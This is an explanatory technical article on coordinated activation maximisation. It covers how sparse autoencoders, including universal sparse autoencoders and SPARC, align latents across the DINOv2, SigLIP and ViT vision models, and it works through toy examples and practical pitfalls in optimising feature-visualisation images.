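# Coordinated activation maximisation: comparing a shared feature in two vision models with optimised images

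## What is activation maximisation, and what would it mean for two models to share a feature?

Activation maximisation studies a neural network by searching for an input that makes one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. In a network that processes images, the result is an image, often called a feature visualisation, which researchers interpret as showing what that part responds to. Coordinated activation maximisation runs this search in each of several networks for a feature they seem to share, then compares the resulting images. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method under that name and is the only study known to have used it.

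### From pixels to activations

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A vision model passes that grid through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations. The constants in the computation, called weights, come from training. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many images and adjusts the weights slightly each time to move the output closer to some target.

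The three models in the published comparison are all vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14. The model turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the "Base" size) and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every patch's vector a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and then a small network processes each vector on its own. After the last layer there are still 196 vectors, one per patch, but because of attention, the vector at one position can depend on pixels far away in the image. For example, a response to "grass" at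 one patch may depend partly on a bird three patches away.

What separates the three models is mainly their training:

- DINOv2 comes from Meta, where Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it without labels or captions on 142 million curated images, by making a "student" network match the output of a slowly updated "teacher" network on different crops of the same image and on patches hidden from the student.
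- SigLIP comes from Google DeepMind, where Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, trained it on images and texts from the web to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.
- The third model, which the comparison simply calls ViT, learned to predict the human-given labels of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

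A unit, or neuron, is one position in an activation vector, such as the fiftieth of 768. A direction is a weighted combination of units. The dot product **a** · **v** measures how strongly a patch with activations **a** excites a direction **v**. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A unit is the direction with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. A feature is a pattern in the input that a unit or direction responds to. In image classifiers, these patterns tend to grow more complex with depth. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, describe edges and corners in the first layer, components such as a door or a leaf in the middle layers, and entire buildings or trees near the end.

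### Gradient ascent on an image

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and changes the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the technique its name, and their procedure is still the skeleton of most later versions:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on it and record the response of the chosen unit.
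3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network yields all of these rates together.
4. Change every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the response.
5. Rescale the image to a fixed overall size, and go back to step 2 until the response has more or less stopped rising.

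Written as a formula, the search is for

x\* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the unit's response, θ stands for the trained weights, x is the image and ‖x‖ is its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the images in the dataset.

The limit on the norm is needed because otherwise there may be no best image. Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit's response is 3 times the first pixel plus 4 times the second. Without a limit, brightening both pixels raises the response forever. If the norm has to be 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a response of 5 and is proportional to the unit's weights. The same holds for any first-layer unit in the networks that Erhan and colleagues studied, where the optimised image reproduces the unit's filter. For deeper units, the best image can't be read from the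 weights in this way. Their response can have many separate peaks, and the starting noise determines which one gradient ascent climbs.

Erhan and colleagues had less trouble with the peaks than they expected. They tried nine random starts for each unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits or tiny patches of natural images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they showed each pattern to other units, they found that it mostly excited the unit they had optimised it for. These results may not hold for modern models, because the largest images in the experiments measured 28 by 28 pixels.

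The idea of activation maximisation is older than the name (Thasarathan and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Williams), but the 2009 report is a good place to start because its stated aim was to compare what different architectures learn. It showed optimised images from two kinds of network, with 36 units per layer for the digits, but it had no way to match units in one network to units in the other.

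Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the method to a large classifier trained on ImageNet. The classifier was a convolutional network, the dominant design before vision transformers, which slides small filters across the image. They maximised the score of a class minus a penalty on the image's squared norm. The target was easy to choose because each output unit corresponds to a labelled class. They maximised the raw score rather than the final probability because the search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others.

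The technique reached the wider public in 2015 through Google's DeepDream images. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise and obtained recognisable images of bananas, but only after requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Without such a constraint, the search tends to end in noise. In their best-known example, the images optimised for the dumbbell class showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The method is attractive because it can reveal things about what a network has learned that its accuracy on ordinary photographs might well hide.

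By 2017, when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, the target could be a single neuron, the same filter at every position, an entire layer or a class. They argued for optimising images rather than only collecting photographs that excite a unit, because optimisation separates what causes a response from what only accompanies the cause. They also found that a unit need not have one preferred image. When they ran several searches for the same unit and rewarded the results for differing from each other, they got visibly different images. One unit's single optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, but the unit responded mostly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon of about the right colour.

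### Why one neuron is often the wrong target

Some of the units that Olah and colleagues examined responded to things with no common theme. One responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and they are a problem for comparing models neuron by neuron, because each may not detect any one thing.

Thasarathan and colleagues adopt a common explanation, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In an invented layer with only two units, grass might point along the first unit, (1, 0), cars along the second, (0, 1), and birds halfway between, at about (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to grass and birds, and the second to cars and birds, so both units are polysemantic even though each feature has its own distinct direction.

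Squeezing more features into a layer than it has numbers makes its output ambiguous. If the layer produces (0.7, 0.7), the patch might contain a bird, or a fair amount of both grass and car, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone. But if most features are absent from most patches, the explanation that uses the fewest features is more likely to be right. A sparse autoencoder is a method for choosing explanations on this basis many thousands of times.

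A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns the activation vector **a** of a patch into a much longer list of numbers, the code **z**. Its decoder tries to rebuild **a** from that code. In the version that Thasarathan and colleagues start from,

**z** = TopK(W(**a** − **b**)) and **â** = **z**D

where W and **b** are learned weights, **â** is the reconstruction and D is the dictionary, a table with one row for each entry of the code. Every row of D is a direction in the model's activation space. Each numbered entry of the code is a latent, and its value sets how much of the corresponding row goes into the reconstruction. The TopK rule keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so that with K = 2 the code (0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0.9) becomes (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0). Training adjusts W, **b** and D to bring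 **â** as close to **a** as possible. In the two-unit layer, a dictionary with rows for grass, car and bird and with K = 1 would have to describe (0.7, 0.7) as a bird, since neither of the other rows can rebuild it alone.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. Thasarathan and colleagues use a universal sparse autoencoder, which gives several models one common list of latents. Its dictionary has 6,144 rows, for activation vectors of at most 768 numbers. The gradient-ascent loop is the same whether the target is a latent or a neuron. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a single feature, but training does not guarantee this. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries, and a latent that combines two things that usually occur together may serve that aim well.

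### Three senses of "shared feature"

Suppose that two models each have a latent which a person would label "grass". The claim that they share a feature could mean at least three things:

1. The two latents respond to the same photographs.
2. They have the same preferred image, so that activation maximisation gives matching results in both models.
3. They play the same part in producing the models' outputs.

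These are easy to confuse, especially when using coordinated activation maximisation, because it displays preferred images and readers naturally take them as a summary of everything else.

An invented example shows how they can differ. Let *g* be the amount of grass in a picture and *b* the amount of bird, each between 0 and 1. Feature A's activation is *g*, feature B's is *g* + *b*/2, and feature C's is the larger of *g* and *b*/2.

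| Photograph | A: *g* | B: *g* + ½*b* | C: larger of *g* and ½*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robin on a lawn | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Empty sea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gull over the sea | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a test collection contains no seabirds, all three features respond to exactly the same photographs. Optimised images would still separate A from B, because adding birds to the grass increases B's response but not A's. The optimised images for A and C, however, could match perfectly, because a plain field of grass is a best possible image for both. The gull is needed to show that C also responds to birds. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) made the related complaint that work on single models had focused on images that excite a unit, with little attention to changes in an image that leave its response the same.

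The grass and the birds come from a real latent, which Thasarathan and colleagues call "brown grass". It responds to grass in photographs, but the images optimised for it in some of the models include birds. They say this suggests that animals also influence the latent. If so, it behaves like feature B in some models and perhaps like feature A in others, though optimised images alone could not rule out feature C.

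Latents that represent the same thing in two models may still affect the models' outputs differently, and neither photographs nor optimised images test this. A classifier might use its grass latent to raise the score for "lawn mower", while another model computes an equally good grass latent that has almost no effect on its output. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that the group's earlier visualisations of neurons left out how those neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The direct test is to change the latent's value inside the model and measure what happens to the output. This is harder to compare across DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT because their outputs differ in kind. The ViT produces scores for 1,000 categories, SigLIP produces a vector to compare with the vector of a text, and DINOv2 produces general-purpose vectors for other programs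 to use. To determine whether grass affects the output in the same way in all three, somebody would first have to give them a common task, for instance by training a simple classifier on top of each.

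## How is the same feature found in two different models?

Activation maximisation needs a target, such as unit 50 or latent 2,107, and coordinated activation maximisation needs one in each model. We can't reuse the first target's number for the second, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and unit 50 in DINOv2 has no particular relation to unit 50 in SigLIP. Suppose a layer has two units, and the next layer computes 2 times the first plus 3 times the second. If we swap the units, along with their incoming weights, and make the next layer compute 3 times the first plus 2 times the second, the network gives the same output for every image. Training starts from random weights, so nothing favours one order over another. The layers may also have different widths, in which case some unit numbers in the wider layer don't exist in the other.

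Sparse autoencoders don't give matching features the same index in two models either. If we shuffle the rows of a dictionary and reorder the encoder to match, the reconstructions stay the same, so two autoencoders trained separately on two models number their features in unrelated ways. The main exception is a model and its fine-tuned copy, which keeps the original numbering of the units. It doesn't apply to DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT, because they have no common starting point.

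If we optimised an image for unit 50 in each model, the two images would probably look different, but only because the numbering of units is arbitrary. We have to match features between the models before comparing their images, and a bad match would make any comparison misleading.

### Matching by responses to the same photographs

Two models with different layers and training can still process the same photographs, so most matching methods compare their responses. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes an early example from *Convergent Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2015). The method predicts each output of a layer in one network as a weighted sum of the outputs of a layer in another, with most weights at zero, and uses the prediction error to measure how similar the layers are. A unit has a good match in this sense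 if a few units in the other network can together reproduce its responses.

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for single units that match single units. They used eight models, three of which were generators (networks that turn random numbers into images). To compare a generator with another model, they did the following:

1. They generated 1,600 images and ran the other model on all of them.
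2. They resized the units' activation maps, which hold a unit's response at every position in the image, to a common grid.
3. For every pair of units, one from each model, they computed the Pearson correlation of the responses over all images and positions.
4. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the five in its own model that correlated best with the other.

Pearson correlation ignores differences in scale, which matters because activation scales differ between models. If one unit responds to four patches with 0, 1, 5 and 2, and another responds with 0, 10, 50 and 20, their correlation is 1. Step 4 removes one-sided matches, where a unit in model A has a best match in model B, but that match correlates more strongly with other units in A.

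Merging units with nearly identical maps typically left about 50 shared concepts for a given dataset and set of models, ranging from heads and shirts to contours and shading. The matched units could be in different layers of their models.

To extend a match to several models, they matched each classifier's units to the generator's units. If a unit in one classifier and a unit in another both match the same generator unit, all three count as the same feature. This is weaker than a direct match between the classifiers, because two units that each correlate at 0.7 with a third can have a correlation with each other anywhere between about −0.02 and 1.

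Single neurons also cover only part of what a network represents. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of the method, which counts two neurons as matched only if each is the other's best match. They used it on language models and on vision models of about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, including the DINOv2 family. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share is only about 40% as large. Untrained networks gave very few matches and no such trend, which suggests that the matches come from what the networks learned, not just from searching so many pairs.

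They attribute the shrinking share to superposition. A neuron that mostly carries one feature tends to recur in other networks, but each network can mix features differently, so a neuron that carries several may have no counterpart. This explanation comes from a mathematical model they built to account for the trend, so it is less certain than the counts. If it is right, comparing neurons will miss many features that two models share.

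Kondapaneni and colleagues compare directions instead. For each model, they collect the images that the model assigns to a class, cut them into patches and decompose the patches' activations into ten concepts. Each concept is a direction, and each patch has a coefficient that measures how much of that direction its activations contain. They then fit a sparse linear map that predicts the first model's coefficients from the second model's activations, and correlate the predictions with the real coefficients over a common set of patches. As a baseline, they predict each model's concepts from its own activations. In their illustration, two models share a "sky background" concept, but the second model represents the first's "bluejay tail" concept poorly.

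They link these differences to the models' behaviour with a replacement test. They replace one concept's real coefficients with those predicted from the other model, rebuild the activations and measure how much the classifier's output changes. Of the methods here, this comes closest to testing whether the feature plays the same part in producing the output.

A high correlation in this method shows that the second model's activations contain the information in the first model's concept. The second model may still lack a corresponding concept of its own, because the prediction may combine many units that have other functions. The fitted weights define a direction in the second model, and one could in principle optimise an image for it, but that direction was chosen to match the first model.

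Kondapaneni and colleagues also warn that two dissimilar concepts can share the same top images and be uncorrelated on the rest. Their fitting procedure makes this more likely, because squared error penalises mistakes on the largest coefficients most. For such cases, they show the patches where the prediction most overestimates and most underestimates the actual value. Correlation over a whole collection is a better test than comparing top images, but the result still depends on what the collection contains. In the invented example of grass and birds, features A and C have a correlation of 1 on any collection without seabirds.

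### One list of latents for several models

The methods above start with each model's own features and then search for matches, which takes a lot of computation. Two models with 40,000 neurons each have 1.6 billion pairs to correlate, and each further model adds more. Thasarathan and colleagues avoid the search by training one sparse autoencoder for all the models, so that latent 2,107, for example, is meant to represent the same feature in each of them.

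Their universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) has one encoder and one decoder per model. Encoder *i* turns the activations **a**ᵢ of a patch in model *i* into a code, and decoder *j* turns a code into predicted activations for model *j*:

**z** = TopK(Wᵢ(**a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ)) and **â**ⱼ = **z**Dⱼ

These are the formulas of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, except that *i* and *j* can be different models. DINOv2's decoder can take a code computed from SigLIP's activations and predict DINOv2's activations for the same patch. Each model has its own dictionary, D. Row 2,107 of DINOv2's dictionary is a direction in DINOv2's activation space, and row 2,107 of SigLIP's dictionary is a direction in SigLIP's. Only the row number links these two rows, and we can't compare them entry by entry because their entries refer to unrelated units.

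Training creates the link by adding up the errors of all the decoders. For a code **z** from any one of M encoders, the loss is

L = ‖**a**₁ − **z**D₁‖ + ‖**a**₂ − **z**D₂‖ + … + ‖**a**ₘ − **z**Dₘ‖, where *m* = M

Each training step then works like this:

1. Draw one model at random and encode a batch of its patch activations.
2. Run the resulting codes through every model's decoder.
3. Add up the reconstruction errors.
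4. Update the encoder and decoder of the model drawn in step 1, and leave the others as they are.

This is a compromise. Encoding and decoding every model at every step would take a lot of memory and computation, while using a random pair of models, one to encode and one to decode, makes learning slow.

Step 4 updates a decoder only when its own model's encoder produced the codes, so training aligns the models mainly by changing the encoders. Each encoder's update depends on the errors of all the decoders, which pushes the encoder towards codes that the other models' decoders can already use.

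### A toy example with two models and three latents

Let model 1 have two units and model 2 have three, and let K = 1, so that each code has a single active latent. The dictionaries are invented:

| Latent | Row in D₁ | Row in D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, grass | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2, car | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3, bird | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.5, 1) |

To keep the arithmetic short, each encoder uses the rows of its own dictionary as its weights, and **b** is zero. A patch containing a bird produces activations (1.2, 1.6) in model 1 and (0, 1.3, 1.6) in model 2.

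To encode the patch from model 1, we take the dot product of (1.2, 1.6) with each row of D₁. This gives 1.2 for grass, 1.6 for car and 0.72 + 1.28 = 2 for bird. TopK keeps only the largest value, so the code is (0, 0, 2).

Decoding into model 1 gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the real activations exactly. Decoding the same code into model 2 gives 2 × (0, 0.5, 1) = (0, 1, 2). The real activations were (0, 1.3, 1.6), so the prediction is off by 0.3 on the second unit and 0.4 on the third. The error is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the total loss for this patch is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

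Suppose model 2 had the same three directions in a different order, with bird as latent 2 and car as latent 3. An autoencoder for model 2 alone would work just as well with this order. But the code (0, 0, 2) from model 1 would now decode to a car in model 2, (2, 0, 0), and the error would be √(4 + 1.69 + 2.56), or about 2.9. The cross-model part of the loss penalises this mismatch in numbering, which has no effect on the models' separate losses.

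### The published settings

The loss only makes sense if **a**₁, **a**₂ and **a**₃ describe the same patch of the same image. Thasarathan and colleagues take all three models' activations from the final layer, citing earlier work suggesting that concepts are easier to extract there. On a 224-pixel image, SigLIP and the ViT have 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while DINOv2 normally has 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. They interpolate DINOv2's vectors onto the coarser grid, so the ones that enter the USAE are blends of neighbouring vectors.

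They also discard the class token in DINOv2 and the ViT. The class token is an extra vector that passes through the layers with the patches and can summarise the whole image. SigLIP has no class token.

Before training, each model's activations are standardised with a mean and standard deviation estimated from 1,000 random samples. Without this step, a model whose activations were ten times larger than another's would contribute errors about ten times larger to the loss, and training would mostly reduce that model's errors.

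The dictionary has 6,144 rows, eight times the largest number of units per patch in any of the three models. Each encoder is a single linear layer, followed by batch normalisation (which rescales each value by its average and spread over the batch) and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The paper's main text gives the error as a norm based on squared differences, but according to the appendix, the authors replaced this with the sum of absolute differences because it made training smoother and the latents easier to interpret. They trained on ImageNet's training images for about three days on one graphics card.

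Even after these steps, vectors for the same position may carry information about different parts of the image, because attention may have mixed in other parts differently in each model. A latent that is active for all the models at one patch may therefore reflect different nearby content in each.

### What the loss leaves open

On their project page, Thasarathan and colleagues describe the concepts shared by all the models as "index-aligned", meaning that the same index stands for the same concept in each model. When the models process a photograph, each encoder computes its own code from its own model's activations. The models therefore share a list of latents, although Thasarathan and colleagues also write of a single shared code. In the toy example, encoding the bird patch from model 2 gives (0, 0, 2.25) instead of (0, 0, 2), so the same latent is active with a slightly higher value.

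The codes can also disagree about which latent is active. Suppose a patch shows a lawn with a small bird on it and produces (1, 0.6) in model 1 and (0, 1.2, 0.4) in model 2. The encoders score the three latents as follows:

| Latent | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Car | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Bird | 1.08 | 1.00 | 2.08 |

Model 1's code contains only the bird latent, and model 2's code contains only the grass latent. The USAE allows this because its loss measures how well each code reconstructs both models' activations, and both codes do this adequately. With a larger K, both latents might fit into both codes, but the same disagreement can occur for any latent close to the cut-off.

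A latent may belong to only one model. If row 2,107 of model 2's dictionary is close to zero, latent 2,107 can represent a feature of model 1 without harming the reconstruction of model 2. The same latent number in both models is therefore a reason to expect a shared feature, but researchers still have to check each latent before comparing images for it.

### SPARC's alternative: the same active latents in every model

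In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) object that the USAE has no explicit rule to make the models use the same latents for the same input. Their own sparse autoencoder, also called SPARC, has one. Its main version covers DINOv2 and the image and text halves of CLIP (a model trained, like SigLIP, to match images with texts). It works on one vector per image or caption, whereas the USAE works on one per patch. It has 8,192 latents, with K = 64.

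SPARC also has one encoder and one decoder per model, but it chooses the active latents jointly. Each model's encoder first computes a score for every latent. SPARC adds each latent's scores across the models and selects the K latents with the largest sums. Each model's code then keeps that model's own scores for those K latents and sets any negative scores and all the other latents to zero.

In the table above, grass has the highest sum, so with K = 1 the codes become (1, 0, 0) for model 1 and (1.2, 0, 0) for model 2. The values still differ, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues want so they can compare how strongly each model responds. But model 1's bird latent is now zero, even though it had the highest score in that model.

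SPARC's training loss also differs from the USAE's. At every step, SPARC computes a code from each model's activations and uses each code to reconstruct the activations of all the models. The loss has separate terms for reconstructing a model's own activations and those of the other models. With three models, each step takes three encodings and nine decodings, compared with one encoding and three decodings in the USAE.

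By their own measures, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues get much closer agreement between models than the USAE does. Some of that agreement comes from the rule itself, though. Because the rule restricts all the models to the same K latents, their use of the same ones isn't evidence that they would have done so independently. A very large score from one model can put a latent in the top K even if the other models barely respond to it. The loss discourages this, since a latent that helps only one model takes the place of one that could help them all, but it doesn't rule it out. Showing that a latent has the same meaning in each model still requires looking at what activates it there.

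### What the shared rule would mean for image synthesis

SPARC's rule has a consequence for coordinated activation maximisation. This is an inference from the equations, and no published experiment has tested it.

In the USAE, the value of latent *k* for model 1 depends only on model 1's activations, which depend only on the image that model 1 receives. Coordinated activation maximisation relies on this independence to optimise a separate image for each model, without running either model on the other's image.

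In SPARC, the value of latent *k* for model 1 is

*z*₁,ₖ = max(0, *h*₁,ₖ) if *k* is among the K largest sums, and 0 otherwise

The sums include the scores of every other model, so we can't compute the formula until we choose those models' inputs. For the patch in the table, model 1 on its own would give the bird latent a value of 1.08, but the value is zero once we include model 2's scores. The gradient is then also zero, because a small change to model 1's image doesn't alter which latent has the largest sum, so gradient ascent can't update the image.

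The simplest way round this is to optimise one image for all the models together. The search then finds only images that keep the sum of the models' activations high, so it may never produce an image that activates the feature strongly in model 1 but weakly in model 2, which is the kind of difference the comparison is meant to find. A joint image might still be useful for showing what the models have in common.

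Another option is to optimise only the image for model 1 and hold the other models' inputs fixed, for example at a photograph of a bird. The result then depends on the photograph. If model 2's scores stay at the values in the table, model 1's bird latent becomes active only when model 1's bird score exceeds its grass score by more than 0.2. A photograph that gave model 2 a higher bird score would lower or remove that threshold. Different photographs could therefore lead to different images from the same starting noise, or to no image at all.

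The last option is to drop the joint rule during image synthesis and either maximise the raw score *h*₁,ₖ or let each model select its own K latents. This restores the independence of the USAE, and something similar seems possible in practice, since Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues query their trained system with captions that have no accompanying image. But the search can then find images for which latent *k* would be inactive under the rule that SPARC was trained with. For those images, the claim that latent *k* means the same thing in both models lacks the support that rule was meant to provide.

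## How are the images optimised across the models?

Once a USAE has given each model its own version of latent 2,107, coordinated activation maximisation runs gradient ascent on each version in turn. For model *i* and latent *k*, Thasarathan and colleagues write the search as

x\*ᵢ = arg max [*z*ᵢ,ₖ(x) − λR(x)]

where x is an image and *z*ᵢ,ₖ(x) is the value of latent *k* in model *i*'s code for it. R is a regulariser, here a penalty that is larger for images of an unwanted kind, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In their experiments they follow MACO, a method from Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) that shifts the waves of light and dark making up an image but keeps the strength of each wave fixed.

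For DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT, the procedure looks like this:

1. Choose a latent *k*, and freeze the weights of the three models and of the USAE.
2. Take one model and create a starting image for it.
3. Run the model on the image and prepare its final-layer patch vectors exactly as for USAE training.
4. Pass the vectors through that model's encoder and record the value of latent *k*.
5. Update the image with the gradient of this value, minus any penalty, and return to step 3 until the search has used up its steps.
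6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other two models with the same *k*, and put the three images side by side.

The optimisation doesn't use the USAE's decoders. A slightly different method would maximise the dot product between a patch's activations and row *k* of the model's dictionary. The two targets can differ because the encoder's weights have to distinguish a latent from similar ones, while the dictionary row only has to help reconstruct the activations.

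### Three separate searches

We can combine the three searches into one by adding up their objectives:

J(x₁, x₂, x₃) = [*z*₁,ₖ(x₁) − λR(x₁)] + [*z*₂,ₖ(x₂) − λR(x₂)] + [*z*₃,ₖ(x₃) − λR(x₃)]

Each image appears in only one of the brackets. Changing x₁ has no effect on the second and third brackets, so the gradient for x₁ is the same as it would be without the other two models. The three images that maximise the total are therefore the best image for each bracket. We could run the DINOv2 and SigLIP searches separately and, apart from random noise, get the same images as if we had run them together.

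Each model's image is probably optimised separately, with the same latent *k* as the target. Thasarathan and colleagues write that *k* is "simultaneously maximized across all aligned models", but also that the goal is to "independently optimize" each image. The two descriptions are consistent if "simultaneously" means that all the models share the target *k* and "independently" describes the computation. Their project page supports this reading, since they describe there how optimising the images "according to each model's encoder" gives one visualisation per model.

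The images are therefore coordinated only through the shared latent number, and this coordination comes from the USAE's training. Leaving SigLIP out of the image synthesis wouldn't change DINOv2's image, but leaving it out of the USAE's training might, because latent *k* could then stand for something else in DINOv2.

This also means the search can't correct a bad match. If latent *k* stood for grass in one model and cars in another, coordinated activation maximisation would produce a good image of each, and nothing in the optimisation would indicate that the two latents were unrelated.

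A program can accidentally make the searches affect one another. Many programs would add up the three objectives and update the images as a batch, which leaves each image's gradient unchanged. But a common safeguard caps the gradient's overall size, and if the cap applies to the whole batch, a large gradient in one model shrinks the steps in the others. Stopping when the total levels off can also end the search too early for a model whose response is still rising slowly.

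### Settings that the paper leaves open

Thasarathan and colleagues say they optimise the images with MACO, but their paper doesn't give the number of steps, the random seeds or the rule for scoring an image with many patches. Anyone trying to reproduce the images would have to look for these settings in the linked code repository. These settings can change what the images look like, so a difference between two models' images is hard to interpret without them.

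The published formula uses one value of latent *k* per image, but the USAE computes a code for each of the image's 196 patches, so the search requires a rule for combining 196 values into one score. Suppose an image has only four patches, and latent *k* has the values 2, 2, 2 and 2 in one candidate image and 6, 0, 0 and 0 in another. The first image scores higher if the rule is the mean (2 against 1.5), and the second scores higher if it is the maximum (6 against 2).

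Optimising the mean tends to cover the image with the feature, while optimising the maximum can produce a single strong instance. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article on ways of representing an image during optimisation, reports that optimising an entire channel of a convolutional network (the same filter at every position) fills the image with copies of the pattern. If we want to compare how large a pattern is in two models' images, or how often it repeats, we should at least use the same rule for both.

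The problem doesn't arise when a sparse autoencoder works on one vector per image, because each latent then has a single value per image. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained one such autoencoder on the averaged final activations of a convolutional network and another on the class token of a vision transformer. Flovik then optimised an image for a "golf ball" latent in the convolutional network, starting from random noise. Round shapes appeared first, followed by objects with the texture of a golf ball.

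The encoder's TopK rule can leave the search without a gradient to follow from the start. In an invented example with K = 2 and raw scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3, TopK sets the third latent to zero. If that latent is the target and a small change to the image raises its raw score from 1.2 to 1.3, its value is still zero, and so is the gradient. The same can happen under SPARC's joint rule. Zero gradients may be common at the start, since only K of the 6,144 latents can be active at a patch and random noise is unlikely to activate the chosen one.

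The obvious remedy is to maximise the raw score. The Kempner Institute's *TopK SAE* documentation describes an encoder, from a public library of sparse autoencoders, that returns both the raw scores and the final code, so a user could maximise either. Thasarathan and colleagues don't say which they maximised or whether they used this library.

Once a latent is among the top K, its value equals its raw score (if positive), and the two searches have the same gradient at that patch. They differ while the latent is inactive. A search on the raw score might end at an image where latent *k* has a high score but K other latents have higher ones, in which case the USAE wouldn't use latent *k* to describe the image. This would be easy to check by running the finished image through the complete encoder.

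During training, the batch normalisation in the USAE's encoders centres each latent's scores on their average over the current batch of patches. Afterwards, software normally switches to fixed averages stored from training. If somebody forgot to switch and encoded a single image, the batch would be that image's 196 patches. The normalised scores for latent *k* would then have the same average whatever the image contained, so changing the image could not raise its average raw score.

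Serre Lab's *Horama*, a software library that includes code for MACO, runs 1,000 steps by default on an image 1,000 pixels wide. At each step it takes six crops of the image and adds noise, with a model input size of 224 pixels. The search therefore maximises the response to crops, and the finished image, shrunk to 224 pixels, may get a different response. Users supply the objective as a function, so even with the library's defaults they still have to decide how to combine patches and what to do about TopK. Serre Lab also advise users to fine-tune the settings and to match the range of pixel values to each model's preprocessing. Tuning each model separately would add another source of differences between the images.

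The seed affects the image even when nothing else changes. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* points out that two searches with the same objective lay out the image differently, with landmarks such as eyes in different places, and that these differences can obscure the smaller ones caused by a change in the objective. Coordinated activation maximisation is vulnerable to this because it runs a separate search for each model. Starting every search from the same noise does not link the searches, and the images can diverge from the first step because each model has its own gradient. We would need several images per model to learn how much of the variation comes from the seed.

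### One image for all the models

A real link requires a different objective. The simplest choice is to optimise one image for all the models, scored by the sum of their responses or by the smallest of them:

- Sum: x\* = arg max [*z*₁,ₖ(x) + *z*₂,ₖ(x) + *z*₃,ₖ(x) − λR(x)]
- Minimum: x\* = arg max [min(*z*₁,ₖ(x), *z*₂,ₖ(x), *z*₃,ₖ(x)) − λR(x)]

No published experiment is known to have tried either with USAE latents, so what follows is reasoning from the formulas.

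In a simple example, images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a length (norm) of at most 1. Model A's response is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and model B's is x₁. Optimising an image separately for each model gives (0.6, 0.8) for A and (1, 0) for B, each with a response of 1 from its own model. The images look quite different, and each gets a response of only 0.6 from the other model.

The two models' responses to a single image sum to 1.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The best image points in the direction (1.6, 0.8), which has length √3.2 ≈ 1.789. Dividing by this length gives (0.894, 0.447), and both models respond to it with about 0.894. Maximising the minimum of the two responses gives the same image here, because any change that raises one model's response lowers the other's.

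So one image can bring both models to 89% of their best response, which we couldn't see from the separate images. But we can't tell from the joint image, (0.894, 0.447), that model B ignores the second pixel, or that the second pixel matters more to A than the first. Two identical models, both with the response 0.894x₁ + 0.447x₂, would give the same image, and only their responses to it, which would both be 1, would distinguish them from A and B. A joint image is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how strongly each model responds to it and how strongly each could respond to an image optimised for it alone.

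The sum and the minimum differ when the models' responses are on different scales. Suppose model B's response is 3x₁, so that it detects the same thing as before but reports it in larger numbers. The results, as a share of each model's best response, are:

| Score for the joint image | Best image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.976, 0.217) | 76% | 98% |
| Minimum | (0.6, 0.8) | 100% | 60% |

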